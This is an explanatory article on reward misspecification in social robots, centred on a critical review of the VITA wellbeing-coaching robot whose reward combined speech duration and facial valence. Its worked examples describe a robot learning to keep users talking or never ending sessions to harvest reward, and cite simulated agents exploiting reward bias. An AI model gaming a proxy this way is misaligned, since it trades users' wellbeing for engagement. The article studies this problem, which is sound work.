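# Reward Misspecification in Adaptive Robots: Speech Duration as a Proxy for User Wellbeing

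## Rewards, proxies and wellbeing

A robot might ask a person about their week and receive one point for every second the person speaks. Over many conversations, its software would adjust its choice of questions to earn more points. The robot's builders, however, hope that a few weeks of these conversations will improve the person's state of mind. A microphone can't measure that, so speaking time serves as a proxy. Researchers call it reward misspecification when a proxy score favours behaviour that the builders would not choose, and it can arise wherever machines learn from people's reactions.

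### How a robot learns from a reward

The robot in this example uses reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Akalin and Loutfi (2021) set out the basic vocabulary in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*. The state is the information the robot has when it must act, such as the topic under discussion and the length of the last reply. An action is something the robot can do next, such as asking a follow-up question or summarising what the person said. The policy is the rule for choosing the next action based on the state. The reward is the number the robot receives after acting, which here is the number of seconds the person spoke.

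Training aims at the total reward over time, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Suppose one question draws 40 seconds of speech now and 20 on the next turn, while another draws 20 now and 60 on the next. With the discount factor γ at 0.9, the first is worth 40 + 0.9 × 20 = 58 and the second 20 + 0.9 × 60 = 74, so training favours the second. With γ at 0, only the immediate reply counts, so training favours the first.

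Akalin and Loutfi found that Q-learning is the most common method in social robotics. The robot estimates the total reward to come from each action in each state, and after each attempt it moves that estimate part of the way towards the result. The procedure doesn't take into account why the person talked. If the estimate for a follow-up question is 30 and the result is 50 (the reward from the reply plus the discounted value of the best next action), a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate to 32. The robot usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries another at random in case it turns out better.

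Designers can stop updating the robot's policy before people start using it. The robot may still ask a different question after a short reply than after a long one, but it follows the same policy with everybody. Designers can also let the policy keep updating during use, so that it changes with each conversation and two people end up with different policies. In *VITA*, Spitale, Axelsson and Gunes (2023) built both kinds for a robotic wellbeing coach whose reward was speech duration plus facial valence, a software estimate of how positive or negative an expression is. Akalin and Loutfi count a separate policy for each user among the main advantages of reinforcement learning in social robots. But a policy that keeps learning is harder to test than a fixed one, because a trial examines only the version users start with.

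### The target and how researchers measure it

The target is the outcome the designers want, which here is the user's wellbeing, meaning how well the person's life or state of mind is going. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a guide for national statistics offices, divides subjective wellbeing into three parts. Life evaluation is a person's considered judgement of their life or some aspect of it. Affect means feelings and emotional states, usually at a particular time. Eudaimonia is the sense that what one does is worthwhile and that one is competent, autonomous and growing. An amusing half-hour can plausibly improve affect without changing the other two.

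Researchers measure wellbeing with validated questionnaires, three of which are especially common. The psychologist Carol Ryff developed the first after complaining that evaluations of wellbeing indexes had dealt largely with the reliability and validity of existing measures (Ryff, 1989). Her scales cover six dimensions: autonomy, environmental mastery, personal growth, positive relations with others, purpose in life and self-acceptance (Ryff, *Psychological Well-Being Scales*). Respondents rate their agreement with each statement on a six-point scale. Examples in *Stress, mental symptoms and well-being in students*, from a Spanish version with 38 statements, include "I have a sense of direction and purpose in life" and "Most people see me as loving and affectionate". The instructions in *Ryff Scales of Psychological Well-Being* (Center of Inquiry in the Liberal Arts at Wabash College, 2021)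 concern how people feel about themselves and their lives, and specify no time period. The scales mostly measure eudaimonic wellbeing.

The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) measures mood. In *Development and Validation of Brief Measures of Positive and Negative Affect*, Watson, Clark and Tellegen (1988) chose ten words for positive affect, including "interested", "enthusiastic" and "proud", and ten for negative affect, including "upset", "afraid" and "irritable". Respondents rate each word from 1 to 5, so the total for each set is between 10 and 50. The researcher chooses the period the ratings cover, and a PANAS score is hard to interpret without knowing that period. Watson and colleagues tried seven periods, from "right now" to "in general", and the average negative score in their mainly student samples was 14.8 for the present moment and 22.1 for the past year.

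Two other PANAS findings matter for judging wellbeing from a single conversation. When 101 students repeated the ratings after eight weeks, their scores for the present moment correlated with their earlier ones at 0.54 for positive affect and 0.45 for negative affect, so a momentary rating reflects a person's usual level as well as their passing mood. Positive and negative affect were only weakly correlated with each other, between −0.12 and −0.23, whatever period the ratings covered, so a coach looking only for signs of enthusiasm could miss a lot of distress.

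The WHO-5 is the shortest of the three, and the World Health Organization has republished it as a free instrument (WHO, 2024). It has five statements, about feeling cheerful, feeling calm, feeling active, waking up rested and having a daily life full of interesting things. Respondents rate how much of the last two weeks each statement was true, from 0 ("at no time") to 5 ("all of the time"). The sum is multiplied by four to give a score from 0 to 100. Answering "more than half of the time" to every statement gives 60, and answering "less than half of the time" to every statement gives 40. The suggested cut-off for poor mental wellbeing is a score below 50, which is a reason for further assessment.

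### Why designers use a proxy

None of these instruments is a practical reward for a robot that has to learn from each turn of conversation. In a programme of four weekly sessions with 20 turns each, WHO-5 scores at the start and end would give only one difference. The robot would have to work out how much of that difference came from each of its 80 actions and how much from the person's sleep, job and family over the same month. Speech duration gives the robot a separate measurement seconds after each action.

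Asking more often does not solve the problem. The OECD estimates in *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) that even a core set of three questions takes about 60 seconds, which could easily be longer than the reply the robot has just heard. Extra questions also cost money and tire respondents. Questions about shorter periods produce noisier answers. The OECD restricts its set of questions on yesterday's feelings to surveys of at least 2,000 people because one person's yesterday may not be typical. An adaptive robot, however, learns from one person. Users also won't reliably do the scoring themselves. Akalin and Loutfi report that people who train a robot with explicit feedback tend to give less of it as they grow bored or tired, and that they give more praise than punishment.

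So designers use a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for the target. A robot can record speech duration immediately and with little effort, and the user only has to talk. Akalin and Loutfi count it as an advantage of signals users show naturally that collecting the reward takes no extra effort. Digital platforms make the same substitution. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) describes how ranking systems use clicks, likes, shares and viewing time as proxies for what people prefer, value and need, and argues that there is a gap between what can be measured and what matters for human welfare.

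A questionnaire score is also a proxy for wellbeing, though a much closer one than speech duration. The OECD advises survey designers not to place its core questions straight after questions that may stir strong emotions or affect how people interpret what follows. A robot that controlled the conversation before the questionnaire could in principle raise the score by influencing the person's emotions or interpretation of the questions, with no lasting change in their life.

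### Engagement, satisfaction, approval and wellbeing

Speech duration is a measure of engagement, but researchers disagree on what engagement means. Oertel, Castellano and colleagues (2020), in *Engagement in Human-Agent Interaction*, reviewed 169 papers on people interacting with robots and virtual characters. Some researchers treat engagement as a state that a person is either in or out of, and others as a process of starting, maintaining and ending a connection. Some include emotion or enjoyment, and many use the word interchangeably with interest, attention or immersion. When the definition includes enjoyment, it is easy to assume that a user who kept talking liked the interaction. It is safer to define engagement more narrowly as observable involvement with a system, such as talking, watching, replying or returning.

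Satisfaction is a person's own judgement that an experience gave them what they wanted from it. (Satisfaction with life as a whole is a different matter, and belongs to wellbeing.) Approval is a favourable verdict that the person expresses, by pressing a thumbs-up button, for instance, or leaving five stars. People can be satisfied without expressing it, and can express approval that they do not feel. Each of the four notions can come apart from each of the others in quite ordinary ways:

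| Pair | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| Engagement and satisfaction | A customer spends 40 minutes on the phone trying to correct a bill and hangs up furious. |
| Engagement and approval | A man reads every post by a politician he detests and never presses "like". |
| Engagement and wellbeing | A student watches a series until three in the morning, several nights a week, and struggles through the days. |
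| Satisfaction and approval | A disappointed diner tells the waiter that everything was lovely. |
| Satisfaction and wellbeing | A woman is pleased with her new haircut in the week of her father's funeral. |
| Approval and wellbeing | A patient leaves a bad review for the physiotherapist whose painful exercises restored his knee. |

These notions often go together, since people tend to return to things they enjoy, and some of what they enjoy is good for them. But evidence about one is not by itself evidence about another. Lerman makes a similar point about platforms, where treating behaviour, preferences and values as interchangeable risks confusing engagement with welfare.

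### When the reward and the target disagree

A reward is misspecified if it ranks some behaviours differently from the target it stands for. Suppose another question would get a person to speak for longer, but a gentle summary would do them more good. A reward based on speech duration would then wrongly rank the question above the summary. The misspecification is in the reward itself, so it exists before any robot has learned anything.

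A misspecified reward may lead to reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward by exploiting the difference between the reward and the target while the target stagnates or falls. Researchers who claim to have observed this have to show both that the reward rose and that the target did not, so they have to measure the target separately. Misspecification need not lead to hacking, because the robot may have no action that exploits the error, or its training may end before it finds one.

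Goodhart's law is the more general observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people or machines optimise it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about British monetary policy in the 1970s. Even a simple ranking can weaken a measure in a related way, as in the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman describes. Participants evaluated songs by unknown artists in a list ordered by earlier downloads. Songs with a few early downloads rose up the list, where more people noticed and downloaded them. The songs' quality, which the experimenters measured in a control condition, predicted their popularity poorly.

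Evidence that people who talked longer in past conversations also felt better afterwards is useful, but it does not make speech duration safe to maximise. Suppose a human coach's records contain three kinds of action (the numbers are invented). Summaries drew 20 seconds of speech and left mood unchanged, requests for another story drew 30 seconds and raised mood by half a point, and follow-up questions drew 40 seconds and raised it by a full point. The correlation between speech and mood is 1. Now suppose a robot has a fourth action that the coach never used, going back over a quarrel at work, which draws 90 seconds and lowers mood by a point. A policy that maximises speech will choose this action, and the correlation across all four actions is about −0.7.

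Maximising speech duration can reduce wellbeing even if the two remain positively correlated. The correlation summarises all cases, but a robot that maximises speech duration chooses the action that scores highest, and that action may be bad for the user. The correlation may also exist because people in good spirits talk more, in which case getting a gloomy person to talk more would not improve their mood. Records of past conversations are not enough to determine whether maximising speech duration would improve wellbeing, because they may not include the actions that increase speech without improving wellbeing.

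## The VITA robotic coach and its reward

VITA, a robotic wellbeing coach from the University of Cambridge, learned first from records of a human coach's conversations and then from its own conversations. Spitale and colleagues built it because people had found earlier robotic coaches repetitive and unresponsive, and the few studies lasting several weeks had found no significant improvement in wellbeing. Their 2023 preprint gives the detailed figures, and the abstract of their 2025 journal version gives the same sample sizes and main findings.

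VITA was meant to improve the wellbeing of healthy adults. *Robots as Mental Well-being Coaches* (Axelsson, Spitale and Gunes, 2024) describes wellbeing coaching as a non-clinical practice that aims to improve a person's mental wellbeing, hope and pursuit of goals. The coach helps the coachee think and make progress. VITA's sessions used positive psychology, a coaching style that focuses on the good things in a person's life. The four exercises covered savouring, gratitude, accomplishment and optimism. The optimism exercise was called "one door closes, one door opens".

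### How a session worked

VITA ran on a QTrobot, a child-like humanoid 90 cm tall with a screen for a face, a camera and microphones. The robot introduced the week's exercise and asked the coachee for a positive memory from the past week. After each reply, the policy chose one of three actions: summarise what the coachee had said, ask a follow-up question, or ask for a new episode, meaning another memory or experience. The session ended after eight turns, or about ten minutes.

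The policy chose only the type of action, and a language model, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, wrote the words. If the policy chose a summary, for instance, the system sent the language model the conversation so far and asked it to summarise what the person had just shared. The reward trained only the policy, so VITA could learn when to ask a follow-up question but not how to word one to draw a longer answer.

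The policy's state was a list of 11 numbers covering the current exercise, the robot's previous actions, how long the coachee had spoken and stayed silent, and whether a separate program had detected an interaction rupture (an awkward moment or a mistake by the robot). It did not include the coachee's words or facial expression. If one coachee talks for 30 seconds about a wedding and another talks for 30 seconds about losing a job, and the other entries match, the policy chooses the same next action for both, and only the language model's wording differs.

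### The reward and the reasons for it

After each turn the robot received the sum of facial valence (FV) and speech duration (SD):

R = FV + SD

The system calculated facial valence as a deviation from the coachee's baseline expression, and Spitale and colleagues normalised speech duration to add it to the facial score. The total has no natural zero point, so its average of −2.72 in the human coach's sessions doesn't mean that those coachees were unhappy.

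The formula gives the two parts equal weight, but the part that varies more from turn to turn will have more influence on what the robot learns. A long answer can also compensate for a less happy face. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one reply scores 0.5 for facial valence and 1.2 for speech duration, and another scores −0.3 and 2.4. The totals are 1.7 and 2.1, so the robot would prefer the action that led to the second reply, even though the user looked less happy.

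Spitale and colleagues included facial valence in the reward because it carries information about a person's emotional state and because an earlier project on a robot waiter had used it in the same way. They included speech duration because they noticed that the human coach in the recordings seemed to decide what to do next based on how much information the coachee had shared.

That observation is a good reason to include speech duration in the state, as VITA did, because a robot that is supposed to make a coach's decisions needs the information the coach relied on. It does not justify including speech duration in the reward. A nurse uses a patient's temperature to decide what to do next, but does not try to make it as high as possible. The human coach may well have taken a long answer as a sign that the coachee had said enough and that it was time to summarise or move on, whereas VITA's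 reward made speech duration something to maximise.

Speech duration is also only a rough measure of how much information the coachee shares, which is what the coach was responding to. A coachee who repeats a story or searches for a word speaks for longer without sharing any more. In a sample conversation in the preprint's appendix, the robot summarises the coachee's plan to take a break from work, and the coachee replies "Yeah". The robot then asks how rest might help, and the coachee answers in a couple of sentences. The question therefore scores higher on speech duration than the summary, which scores almost nothing even if it left the coachee feeling understood.

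Still, speech duration has some merit as a reward. The exercises consist of recalling good experiences and describing them, so a coachee who answers in two words is hardly doing them, and a robot that gets this person to say more has probably helped. Longer answers are a problem because the formula keeps rewarding more speech even after the coachee has said enough.

### Learning from one coach, then from each coachee

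For the pre-training, Spitale and colleagues recorded one human wellbeing coach giving the four exercises, each about 15 minutes long, to five people over video calls. All five were researchers aged 29 to 33 at the team's own laboratory, the Affective Intelligence and Robotics Lab in Cambridge. The recordings came to 5.5 hours and 748 samples. The team labelled the coach's actions and trained a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to make the estimates in Q-learning. Two related methods gave similar results.

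The team wanted the robot to emulate a human coach, but a deep Q-network learns to prefer whichever of the coach's actions led to more speech and happier faces, even in situations where the coach usually did something else. This preference could not be corrected from the data, which consisted of video and transcripts and did not record whether anyone's wellbeing had improved.

Each coachee in the later workplace study started with a copy of this pre-trained policy, which then kept learning from their replies. Four sessions of eight turns gave each copy about 32 more decisions to learn from. This isn't much for a policy that chooses among three actions based on 11 numbers, especially as the robot uses some of those decisions to experiment.

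Spitale and colleagues decided to let the policy keep learning based on a pilot study with four people. Each person did the exercises with a robot that followed a fixed script, and again with one of two trained versions, which either kept the pre-trained policy unchanged or continued to update it. The reward tended to rise over the four sessions when the policy kept updating, and showed no consistent trend when it didn't. Participants also had a better impression of both trained versions than of the scripted robot. Spitale and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small for statistical tests. Different people also used the two trained versions. The pilot questionnaires covered attitudes to the robot and the experience of using it, so the comparison doesn't show whether either version improved wellbeing.

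### Safeguards

The team took several precautions, mostly because of the language model. OpenAI's moderation service checked the coachee's words and the model's replies for subjects such as self-harm and sexual content. If it flagged the coachee's words, the robot would call the answer "very inappropriate", end the session and call a researcher. This is a harsh reply to someone who has just mentioned self-harm, although it does bring in a person. The team also tested the model beforehand with provocative statements, including one about punching someone. The robot's opening and closing lines followed a script, in line with practitioners' advice that a robotic coach should vary its words only within limits. During the workplace study, two researchers monitored the sessions from another room.

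These measures mainly govern what the robot says and have little effect on what it learns from the reward. An exception is the eight-turn limit, which the team introduced to keep sessions to about ten minutes. It also prevented the robot from collecting more reward by adding turns, so the robot could increase its reward only through longer replies or more positive expressions.

### The workplace study

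The main study took place at Cambridge Consultants, a technology company. The team screened 25 employees and excluded eight whose answers to standard questionnaires indicated more than mild anxiety or depression. The other 17 met the robot once a week for four weeks and were not paid. They completed Ryff's scales a week before the first session, after each session and at the end.

| Measure | Earlier value | Later value |
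|---|---|---|
| Reward (mean) | −2.80 in week 2 | −0.06 in week 4 |
| Speech duration (median) | 13.81 in week 2 | 18.23 in week 4 |
| Personal growth (median) | 5 before the study | 13 after it |
| Positive relations with others (median) | 8 before the study | 17 after it |
| Purpose in life (median) | 7 before the study | 14 after it |
| Self-acceptance (median) | 8 before the study | 13 after it |

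Spitale and colleagues conclude from the first row that the robot had learned to adapt to each person. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the two figures. The mean reward in week 3 was −3.16, slightly below week 2, so the whole increase came in the final week. Week 1 does not fit the upward trend either, which the team attributes to the robot's early experiments with each new person. The team also divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by four, to 0.0125, because making several comparisons raises the chance of a false positive. The increases to week 4 do not meet this threshold, since with 17 people the reported t-values of −2.42 and −2.47 correspond to p-values between 0.02 and 0.03.

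The increase in speech duration is better supported. The median rose by about a third between week 2 and week 4 (p < 0.01). The preprint gives no unit, but if it is seconds per reply, which is plausible, a typical reply grew by four or five seconds. Spitale and colleagues attribute the rise in the reward to this change and report no corresponding rise in facial valence.

A comparison with the human coach shows that the reward is a poor measure of coaching quality. The coach's sessions averaged a reward of −2.72, and the robot's fourth session averaged −0.06. If the team normalised both sets of data in the same way, the robot scored well above the professional whose sessions it had learned from. Yet several coachees said in interviews that the robot lacked empathy, and one felt that it had not understood her "as a person".

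Ryff's scales measure wellbeing much more directly, and four of the six subscales improved significantly, all except autonomy and environmental mastery. Coachees also reported benefits in interviews. One who had arrived in a bad mood said that the session helped, and another described feeling better after reflecting on himself. The preprint doesn't give the range of possible scores on each subscale, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. But the medians rose by 60% to 160% after a total of roughly 40 minutes of conversation. Such a large change in people who were already fairly well is a reason to look for other explanations.

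### What else could explain the results

The four-week study had no control group, so it cannot show that the robot caused the improvement in wellbeing. Employees who volunteer for a wellbeing programme may expect to feel better and answer accordingly. Filling in the same questionnaire several times may also have affected their answers, and their work or personal lives may have become easier over the month. Even if the programme did help, the benefit may have come from the exercises, which direct people's attention to good experiences regardless of who delivers them or what reward the robot optimises.

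VITA's coachees improved in wellbeing, whereas the team's earlier four-week study at the same company, using robots that followed a fixed script, found no significant improvement. This comparison does not isolate the effect of rewarding speech, because VITA differed from the scripted robots in several ways at once. It had a language model that could respond to what people said, a policy that kept learning, and a different fourth exercise, because coachees had found the original one particularly difficult. The language model alone could account for much of the difference, since coachees praised how well the robot understood what they said and how relevant its questions were.

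The scripted robots also provide the best reason to doubt that VITA's policy caused the increase in speech. *Longitudinal Evolution of Coachees' Behavioural Responses to Interaction Ruptures* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2023) analysed recordings of the 26 employees who had met them. These robots couldn't learn, and their follow-up questions didn't depend on the coachee's answers. Even so, the coachees' median speaking time rose from 42.27 in the first week to 106.14 in the fourth. The researchers attributed this to people becoming more comfortable and confident with the robot. VITA's coachees had just as much opportunity to get used to their robot, so familiarity could also explain why they spoke more.

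Most of the increase with the scripted robots came between the first and second weeks, whereas VITA's significant increases came after the second week, so familiarity may not fully explain them. But familiarity can produce a large rise in speech even when the robot doesn't learn, and a study with no comparison group cannot separate the effect of familiarity from that of the robot's learning.

The weekly change of exercise is another possible cause, since some subjects give people more to say. With the scripted robots, the week 4 exercise asked about optimism, and coachees found it the hardest. Their silences grew longer that week and their voices quieter, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of deeper reflection. If a change of exercise can alter speech and silence that much with a robot that never learns, it could also have contributed to VITA's longer replies in week 4, when the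 entire rise in the reward occurred. The team could have checked this by giving different people the exercises in different orders.

Coachees also adapted to the robot. One said that the robot was adapting to her, but that she had also adjusted the way she spoke. In the questionnaire, coachees gave an average of 3.82, apparently out of five, to the statement that they were adapting to what the robot was saying, and 4.11 to the statement that the robot's speech was adapting to them. With the scripted robots, the median share of session time taken up by robot mistakes, such as interrupting the coachee, fell from 16% in the first week to 6% in the fourth. These robots followed the same script throughout, so the most likely explanation is that people learned when to speak and how long to wait.

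The robot's choices would be better evidence than the reward of what it learned. If VITA learned to get people talking, it should have come to favour some of its three actions, perhaps asking more follow-up questions and giving fewer summaries. Spitale and colleagues logged every action, but the preprint doesn't report how often the robot chose each one or whether this changed from week to week. Without these figures, readers can't tell what the policies learned, or whether 32 decisions were enough for them to learn anything.

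The study showed no harm. Coachees reported little tension and few negative feelings, and they were mostly satisfied with the number of follow-up questions (3.88). Nobody in the published interviews complained that the robot had kept them talking. This is only mild reassurance about the reward, since the study involved 17 healthy adults, short sessions and a policy with little time to learn. It provides no evidence about people with depression or anxiety, whom the team excluded.

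### The rupture detector

VITA had one component that might have detected when a conversation was going badly, a neural network called the rupture detector. It examined ten-second segments of audio and video for signs that the coachee felt awkward or that the robot had made a mistake. The team trained it on 100 videos from the study with the scripted robots. One team member had marked the ruptures in those videos by hand, and without a second annotator, the team could not measure how closely two people would agree on them.

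In tests on people whose data it had not seen, 81% of the stretches the chosen version flagged contained a rupture (its precision), but it found only 53% of the stretches that did (its recall). A version that used only sound had nearly the same precision, 78%, and a much higher recall, 73%. Spitale and colleagues passed it over because, after discussions with a human coach, they decided that reacting to a rupture that hadn't happened would be a serious mistake in a coaching session. That makes sense for a robot that interrupts the conversation to apologise, but for researchers who want to know how often conversations went wrong, missing almost half of the ruptures is the more serious error.

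The detector flagged nothing in the workplace study. The abstract lists this among the main results, and the team calls it promising, but when they checked five randomly chosen video clips, they found an average of about three ruptures per session, each lasting around three seconds. Some coachees also complained in interviews about interruptions and slow responses. The sessions were still clearly better than those with the scripted robots, which had 15 to 20 ruptures of about ten seconds each.

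If those clips were typical, the 68 planned sessions contained roughly 200 ruptures. At the 53% recall measured in the tests, the detector would have flagged about 100 of them. It flagged none, so its recall in the new setting was probably far lower. Spitale and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not have generalised. One possible reason is that a three-second rupture fills less than a third of a ten-second stretch, whereas the ruptures in the training videos were long enough to fill most of one.

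This matters for the policy as well as the evaluation. The detector's output was the only entry in the state designed to show that something had gone wrong, and it was "absent" throughout the study, so the policy could not respond to ruptures. The reward had no term for ruptures either, so an awkward exchange lowered the reward only if it shortened the user's reply or showed up in the facial score.

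### The causal re-analysis

Two years after the preprint, part of the team reanalysed the data to look for causes. In *Exploring Causality for HRI*, Spitale, Babu and colleagues (2025) analysed whole sessions and, separately, individual turns. Neither analysis provides the missing evidence linking speech duration to wellbeing.

The analysis of whole sessions used structural equation modelling, which fits a set of linear relationships between variables. It related coachees' facial movements and voices to questionnaires completed after each session on their mood (PANAS), their impression of the robot, and the working relationship between coach and coachee. Louder speech was associated with a better impression of the robot and a stronger working relationship. Tightened eyelids, which the researchers link to tension or stress, were associated with a worse impression and a weaker relationship.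 The reported links with mood were few and weak. The only one with a published estimate is a coefficient of −0.063 for raising the chin, and none of the voice measures has a published link with PANAS.

This model was the only one that included a wellbeing outcome, and it left out speech duration, the part of the reward that had driven the reward's increase. The researchers' list of variables marks speech duration and silence duration as used only in the analysis of individual turns. The model therefore could not have shown whether longer speech improved or worsened mood.

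The turn-by-turn analysis did include speech duration, but it had no wellbeing outcome because coachees filled in questionnaires only after a session. The researchers used the Fast Causal Inference algorithm, which uses statistical dependence between variables to find possible causal links and allows for unmeasured causes, such as a coachee's mood that day. They ran it on 30 random subsets of the data and kept the links that appeared in most runs. One of these was a potential causal link between speech duration and the reward.

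That link follows from the formula, because a longer reply raises the reward by definition, whatever talking does for the coachee. Spitale and colleagues note that the finding matches how they defined the reward. A more useful analysis would put speech duration and the PANAS scores into the same session-level model, since the team has both for these coachees. This would compare the reward with its target, though with 17 people and no random assignment it could not show whether talking longer improved anyone's mood.

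## How a robot rewarded for speech could learn to keep people talking

The published results don't show what VITA's policies learned, but the reward is simple enough that we can work out what a robot with the same three actions would learn to prefer. We can start with the sample conversation from Spitale and colleagues in which the coachee answered a summary with only "Yeah". The coachee is doing a gratitude exercise and gives the name Micol, which is the first author's first name, so this is probably a demonstration by the team and not a session from the workplace study.

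The robot takes five actions between its scripted lines. When it asks for another thing to be grateful for, the coachee answers in 29 words. The coachee answers its three follow-up questions in 14, 27 and 17 words, but responds to its only summary with one word. One conversation can't show how often summaries get such short replies, but the pattern is plausible because people feel obliged to answer a question, whereas they can just nod at a summary.

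### An eight-turn session

Every number in this table is invented. The speech and valence scores are relative to an average turn, so a negative speech score means a shorter reply than average. The benefit is the action's effect on the coachee's wellbeing, which the robot cannot measure.

| Action | Speech duration | Facial valence | Reward | Unseen benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a new episode | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
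| Ask a follow-up question | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Summarise | −1.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.8 |

The benefits reflect one plausible view of coaching. Recalling another pleasant memory helps the coachee a little, thinking about what a memory meant helps more, and feeling understood helps most. A summary has a benefit of 0.8 if the coachee has said something new since the last summary, and none otherwise. The answer to the robot's opening question counts as something new.

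A robot that asks for a new episode on all eight turns earns a reward of 8 × 0.7 = 5.6 and produces a benefit of 8 × 0.2 = 1.6. If it instead repeats a cycle of new episode, follow-up question and summary, eight turns contain three new episodes, three follow-up questions and two summaries. The reward is then 2.1 + 0.9 − 1.2 = 1.8, and the benefit is 0.6 + 1.5 + 1.6 = 3.7. Training would favour asking for a new episode every turn, which earns about three times the reward but produces less than half the benefit.

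| What the robot does for eight turns | Reward | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Always asks for a new episode | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| Always asks a follow-up question | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Repeats new episode, follow-up, summary | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Alternates follow-up questions and summaries | −1.2 | 5.2 |
| Always summarises | −4.8 | 0.8 |

The most beneficial policy has a negative reward, but reversing the reward wouldn't fix the problem. A robot that minimised the original reward would summarise on every turn, and after the first summary it would have nothing left to summarise.

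The coachee in this example still benefits from the robot that maximises speech, but less than they could have. Questionnaires given before and after the sessions could therefore show an improvement, as VITA's did, even with a poor reward.

A robot that plans ahead would do no better here, because each action earns the same reward whatever came before it. In a real conversation, someone who feels understood may say more on the next turn. A summary earns 1.3 less immediate reward than a new episode, so with the discount factor γ at 0.9, it would have to raise the next turn's reward by more than 1.44 to be the better choice. A robot could learn to summarise if summaries had that effect, but it would be using them to get longer answers.

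The conclusion also depends on the benefit values invented for the example. If each new episode were worth more than 0.8, asking for one every time would be best for the coachee. That could be true for exercises that consist largely of recalling good experiences. The example therefore shows what could happen under this reward, but it is not evidence that VITA gave its coachees worse sessions.

The example also leaves out random variation in the rewards. In the human coach's recordings, rewards had a standard deviation of 5.59, which is large compared with the differences between actions in the example. If the example's rewards varied as much, the robot would need to try each action about 150 times before the difference in average reward between a new episode and a summary reached twice its standard error, and more than 1,500 times for a new episode and a follow-up question. A VITA policy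 made about 32 decisions with each coachee, although it could have learned the larger of these differences beforehand from the 748 recorded samples.

### Changing the weights

Designers could correct this by giving facial valence more weight, but the weight would have to be large. If they multiply valence by w, a new episode earns 0.6 + 0.1w and a summary earns −1.0 + 0.4w. The summary earns more only when 0.3w is greater than 1.6, which means a weight above about 5.3, so the robot would behave as before even if valence counted five times as much as speech.

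Above a weight of 5.3, the robot starts to summarise on every turn, and the benefit falls from 1.6 to 0.8. A real coachee would presumably stop smiling after a few summaries, which might change the robot's behaviour again. No weight makes the robot prefer follow-up questions. They have the same valence score as new episodes but a lower speech score, so their reward is always 0.4 lower. Their only advantage is a greater benefit, which neither part of the reward measures.

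Weighted sums have another weakness, even when every part of the reward measures something worth having. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), a paper on training language models, explains that fixed weights provably miss some of the best available compromises. Suppose follow-up questions drew slightly happier faces, with a valence of 0.15 instead of 0.1. They would then be a compromise, drawing longer replies than summaries and happier faces than new episodes. But no single weight would make a follow-up question beat both alternatives, because the weight would have to be above 8 for it to beat a new episode and below 4.8 for it to beat a summary.

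Trying many weights may not help much either. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared ways of combining several rewards into one number (MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning) and found that many different weights led to solutions the program had already discovered. The same happens in the coaching example, where all weights from 0 to 5.3 produce one policy and all higher weights produce another. In the 2025 study, a non-linear formula did better than the weighted sum in one experiment and worse in another.

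### Letting the robot decide when to stop

VITA's sessions had a fixed number of turns, so its policy never had to choose between continuing and finishing. Suppose a later version could also end the session, after which it would receive no more reward. In the example, each further request for a new episode earns another 0.7, so the robot gains by never ending the session. Twenty turns earn 14 and a hundred earn 70. Discounting doesn't remove the incentive, because each extra turn still adds some reward even though the total levels off near 7 with γ at 0.9.

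Subtracting 1 from the reward for every turn leaves the three actions earning −0.3, −0.7 and −1.6. Every further turn then lowers the robot's total, so its best choice is to end the session at once. If every session has eight turns, the subtraction does not change which policy is best, because it lowers every policy's total by 8. Always asking for a new episode then earns −2.4 and the three-action cycle earns −6.2, so the gap between them is still 3.8.

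Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) explain in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy only if the possible courses of events from a given point differ in length. They give the example of a program that loses 1 point for every step it takes towards a goal on a grid. If it gains 1 point per step instead, its best policy is to avoid the goal.

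VITA's reward averaged −2.72 in the human coach's sessions. A robot that expected this reward on every turn, and could end the session at any time, would do so immediately. A policy that adapts to each person would probably treat people differently, since rewards varied a great deal around that average. If a quiet coachee's speech scores were all 1 point below those in the example, the robot could earn at most −0.3 per turn. It would keep the talkative coachee indefinitely but end the quiet coachee's session, even if that person only needed a few minutes to warm up.

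Engineers can add such a constant without intending to affect the length of a session. One common way to normalise speech duration is to subtract an average, and if that average comes from a talkative group instead of a quiet one, every reward falls by the same amount. Real people tire, so their replies might shorten as the session goes on. Suppose the reward for a new episode starts at 0.7 and falls by 0.1 each turn, so that the robot gains nothing after the seventh turn. Subtracting 0.25 from every reward would make it stop after five turns, and adding 0.25 would keep it going for ten. Neither change would affect how much the coachee benefits from each turn.

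Learning programs have behaved like this in simulations. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied programs that learn to imitate an expert and receive more reward the more expert-like each step appears. One common version of this reward is never negative. In their illustration of it, the expert reaches the goal in two steps, with rewards of about 0.3 and 0.477. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the expert's route has a total reward of about 0.77. A program that returns to the start once, repeats the first step and then finishes gets about 1.06, even if the step back has no reward.

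*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports experiments in which programs with positive rewards failed to learn the task and always ran to the time limit. In tasks that could end in several ways, programs with negative rewards finished sooner but succeeded less often. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, includes a three-state task designed to expose this problem. None of these simulations involved people or conversation, but they show that programs learn the behavior their rewards favor.

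Designers of telephone information systems usually choose a reward that favours short conversations. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) describes a restaurant information line for Cambridge that earned 20 points for a successful call and lost one point for each turn, so a successful call earned 15 points if it took 5 turns and 8 if it took 12. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for On-line Dialogue State Tracking* (2020) states the assumption behind such penalties, that shorter dialogue is better.

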